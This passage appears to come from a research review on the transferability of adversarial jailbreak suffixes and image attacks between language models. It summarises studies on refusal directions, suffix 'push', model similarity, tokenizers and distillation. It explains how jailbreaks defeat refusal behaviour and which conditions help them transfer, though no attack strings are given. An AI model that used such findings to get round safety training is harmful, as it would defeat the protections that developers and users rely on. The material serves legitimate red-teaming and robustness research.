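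Gupta and colleagues call an image attack on a vision-language model a representation-space attack because the image reaches the language model as vectors. But the attacker changes pixels, as in an attack on an image classifier, so both are data-space attacks by the usual definition. The distinction between the two spaces therefore doesn't by itself predict which pixel attacks will transfer. The differences measured behind the projector are better evidence. Gupta and colleagues also list studies in which image attacks on vision-language models did transfer, though these attacks had other goals, such as eliciting toxic text in general or targeting one particular request.

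A later version for the ICLR conference, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that activation changes also fail to transfer between classifiers trained on ImageNet. Its abstract calls alignment "the key mechanism", a stronger claim than in the earlier version, which described alignment as one sufficient condition, possibly among others. The paper also argues in its abstract that text enters models through a shared tokenizer, which is only partly true because models from different developers often split the same string into different tokens.

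### Why suffixes fail although they are text

The proof doesn't explain the failures that Meade and colleagues found. An adversarial suffix is a data-space attack, so it would transfer perfectly between two models that compute the same function. Real chat models compute different functions, and two that respond alike to nearly all ordinary requests may still respond differently to a string that was in neither model's training data.

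Suppose two models refuse when a score is positive. Model A computes the score as $a - 2b$ and model B as $a + b$. For all ordinary text, $b$ is zero, so no test on ordinary text can reveal the difference. Both models give a harmful request with $a = 1$ a score of 1 and refuse it. If a suffix raises $b$ to 1, A's score falls to −1 and it complies, while B's rises to 2 and it still refuses.

This is compatible with Stevinson and colleagues' finding that transfer between toy networks depended on the angles between features, because networks with different angles compute different functions.

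### What a suffix does to the target's activations

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied which requests and suffixes are associated with successful transfer. For each of four chat models, they ran Zou and colleagues' search 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't built for, or 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

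The researchers defined three measures based on a model's refusal direction, $v$. Let $a$ be the activation for a request alone and $a'$ the activation for the request with a suffix.

- Refusal connectivity is $a \cdot v$. It measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is $a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$. It measures how far the suffix lowers that value.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of $a' - a$ that is perpendicular to $v$.

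For example, suppose the refusal direction is (2, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (2.8, 1.2) to (1.4, 2.0). Without the suffix, the dot product of the activation and the refusal direction is 2.8 × 2, or 5.6, which is the refusal connectivity. The suffix lowers the dot product to 1.4 × 2, or 2.8, so the suffix push is 5.6 − 2.8, or 2.8. Only the second coordinate is perpendicular to the refusal direction, and it rises from 1.2 to 2.0, so the orthogonal shift is 0.8.

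These two figures aren't directly comparable. The activation moved only 1.4 along the refusal direction, and the push is twice that because the direction has a length of 2. Ball and colleagues rescaled every measure to a standard deviation of 1 before comparing the measures' effects.

#### The regression results

They estimated the probability of success with a logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 \Delta + \beta_3 \delta + \text{products of pairs}$$

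Here $s$ is the refusal connectivity, $\Delta$ the suffix push and $\delta$ the orthogonal shift. The regression also allows some requests to be easier and some suffixes to be stronger than these measures imply. The table gives the coefficients for transfer between requests on the same model. All are statistically significant except the one for refusal connectivity on Llama 3.2.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Vicuna (13B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
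|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Share of variation explained by the measures | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

For Qwen, $\beta_0$ is −3.51, so an average combination has a success probability of about 3%. If the suffix push is one standard deviation higher, $z$ rises to −0.46 and the probability rises to 39%. For Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the probability only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

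Suffix push had the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity had a larger one. Orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. On its own, it was associated with more success in all four models, but its coefficient in the joint regression was negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that push an activation far from the refusal direction probably also shift it orthogonally, so the push may account for some of the apparent effect of orthogonal shift.

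The other two coefficients have the signs expected if the activation's final position along the refusal direction determines whether the model refuses. That position is refusal connectivity minus suffix push, or 5.6 − 2.8 = 2.8 in the example. A request that starts higher needs a larger push to end at the same point.

Arditi and colleagues had already shown that suppressing the refusal direction reduces refusals, so a suffix that stops a model from refusing should usually have a large push on that model. The push describes how a successful suffix works, but doesn't explain why a suffix built on one model produces a push in another. For Llama 3.2, the three measures explain only 19% of the variation. Accounting for the specific request and suffix raises this to 66%, so much of the variation depends on properties that the measures miss.

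#### Similar requests

The similarity between two requests explains little about whether a suffix built for one will work on the other. Ball and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between vectors for the two requests, taken either from the chat model or from a separate sentence model. Greater similarity went with more transfer in every case, but it explained at most 4.8% of the variation, and almost none for Vicuna. With 990,000 observations, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

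#### Llama 3.2 and Qwen

The researchers also tested suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen and suffixes from Qwen on Llama 3.2. The Llama 3.2 suffixes transferred better, and their success on Qwen depended on the three measures in much the same way as that of Qwen's own suffixes. So few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 that none of the measures had a statistically significant effect.

Similarity between two models can't explain why suffixes transfer better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2, because it is the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned model, so a suffix that overcomes its refusals might also be strong enough for Qwen. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with suffixes optimized on the model itself, and Llama 3.2 was the hardest. The asymmetry may therefore reflect the target's weakness more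 than the suffix's strength, and one pair of models isn't enough to separate these two effects.

### How transfer can be both well established and poor

Ball and colleagues describe transfer as "empirically well-established," but they also count success on new requests to the same model as transfer, and such cases make up nearly all of their data. Meade and colleagues questioned only transfer between models, so their results do not necessarily contradict that description.

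The studies also had different aims. To find out what successful transfers have in common, researchers need some successes but not a high success rate. In one sample from Llama 3.2, with 100 suffixes from the standard search and 20 requests, 29 of 2,000 combinations succeeded, or 1.45%. A rate this low still yields thousands of successes in 990,000 combinations. Meade and colleagues wanted to know whether a typical suffix would work on a new model, so for their purpose a rate of 1% or 2% counts as failure.

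On transfer between models, Ball and colleagues also cite studies of readable prompts, which may transfer for different reasons than meaningless strings do. Their own results show poor transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, consistent with what Meade and colleagues found.

### Shared representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies from every model to each prompt. They didn't build the attacks on any of the 20 models, so the study tests whether prompts that work on one model also work on another.

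They measured the similarity of two models on 10,000 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. They then divided the number of neighbor pairs found in both models by the number found in either. If an instruction's three closest neighbors are b, c and d in one model and b, c and e in the other, the models share two of four pairs, for a similarity of 0.5.

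Rotating the activations doesn't change this measure, because rotation preserves all distances. The measure would therefore be a poor guide to whether soft prompts transfer, but it suits text attacks, which rotation doesn't affect either.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well an attack's strength on one model (the source), measured as its average score over ten replies, predicted its success on another (the target). They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher score on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Pairs of very similar models never had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs also had a high one. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose more steadily with similarity.

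AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. If only one of 100 prompts works on the target and that prompt is also the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1. The researchers also counted a prompt as successful if the best of ten replies scored at least 0.5, which is an easier test than judging a single reply.

Similar models often come from the same family and share training data, tokenizers and safety training, so the correlation between similarity and transfer doesn't show which of these matters. The researchers therefore took three pairs of models from different families and made each pair more alike by training one model on the other's replies to harmless requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. Transfer to the imitated model increased in all three, although the training data included none of that model's replies to harmful requests.

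This is the study's best causal evidence. But similarity rose early in training and then leveled off, while transfer followed a different curve. The researchers suggest that similarity at one layer doesn't capture everything that affects the reply. Training on another model's replies may also change things other than the arrangement of activations, such as the student's style.

The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that prompts with a persona transferred far more often than prompts in a cipher. The researchers suggest that natural language uses representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. If so, meaningless suffixes might also transfer less often, as ciphers do.

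### Other candidate causes

Researchers have suggested several more specific reasons why suffixes fail on other models. The evidence for each is incomplete because models that differ in one of these respects usually differ in others too.

#### Different tokenizers

A suffix search chooses tokens, but the attacker sends them as text, which the target model's tokenizer may split differently. One tokenizer might split the made-up string "lampcup" into "lamp" and "cup", and another into "lam", "pc" and "up", so the two models would receive different embeddings. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports that suffixes built on a single model transferred less when the source and target models' tokenizers split them more differently.

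*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested suffixes meant to make reasoning models write longer answers. Suffixes from Qwen worked better than those from Llama on two models that, according to the paper, use Qwen's tokenizer. The paper hypothesizes that the shared tokenizer is the cause but does not test this. Qwen's developers also made one of the two models, QwQ, so it probably shares much more with Qwen than a tokenizer.

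Meade and colleagues' results show that a shared tokenizer isn't enough for suffixes to transfer. Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat use the same tokenizer, yet suffixes from each model failed on the other. A shared tokenizer isn't necessary either, since suffixes from Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5, which has a different one. A mismatch probably makes some transfers less likely, but it can't explain most of the pattern of successes and failures.

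#### Different safety training

There is more evidence for safety training as an explanation, mainly Meade and colleagues' finding that suffixes transferred more often to models that had learned to refuse by imitation. But the type of training doesn't reliably predict robustness. Ball and colleagues list preference training for Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 but not for Vicuna, yet Qwen was the easiest of the four to attack with its own suffixes. The amount and content of the training may matter more than the method, and the models also differed in size.

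Angell and colleagues argue that transfer comes from shared representations, not from flaws in safety training. Their experiment shows that transfer can rise without one model copying another's refusals. But the target's safety training stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that refusal training is unimportant. A suffix could depend on representations that two models share and still fail on the one with stronger refusals.

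#### Distillation and common origin

Zou and colleagues guessed that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies helped their suffixes work on GPT-3.5. Angell and colleagues' experiment with distillation, in which one model learns from another's replies, supports this guess, although it used other models.

Attacks also transfer more easily between models that started from the same parameters. Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts transferred between the 13 versions of one model, and Schaeffer and colleagues' image attacks transferred partially between models with identical starting parameters. The evidence that a common origin helps is stronger than the evidence about tokenizers, because in several of these experiments the researchers themselves created the relationship between the models.

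A shared family name is a weaker sign that two models are similar, as the failed transfers between the two Llama 2 models show. Developers may use the same methods for several sizes of a model but train each size separately.

#### Overfitting to the source model

A search that uses only one model can exploit any weakness of that model, including ones that no other model shares. Nakkiran's images, which didn't depend on shared non-robust features, showed that such weaknesses exist.

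Rando and colleagues' attacks on Chameleon are a clear case, since some of their images worked only while the approximating network was in place. *Snare* (2026) describes the same experiment as Du and colleagues' *TrapSuffix* and adds that suffixes built on a defended model also rarely worked on the original model. This is weaker evidence because the defense was designed to make suffixes fail.

If overfitting were the main reason attacks fail to transfer, building an attack on several models should help. It usually did in the experiments with reading-comprehension models, but Gupta and colleagues found no clear difference between using one and seven source networks in their CIFAR-10 tests. Meade and colleagues' suffixes failed on several preference-trained models even when the search used four source models. Overfitting also can't easily explain why the same suffixes built on Vicuna worked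 on some models and failed on others, unless the models where they worked share some of Vicuna's weaknesses.
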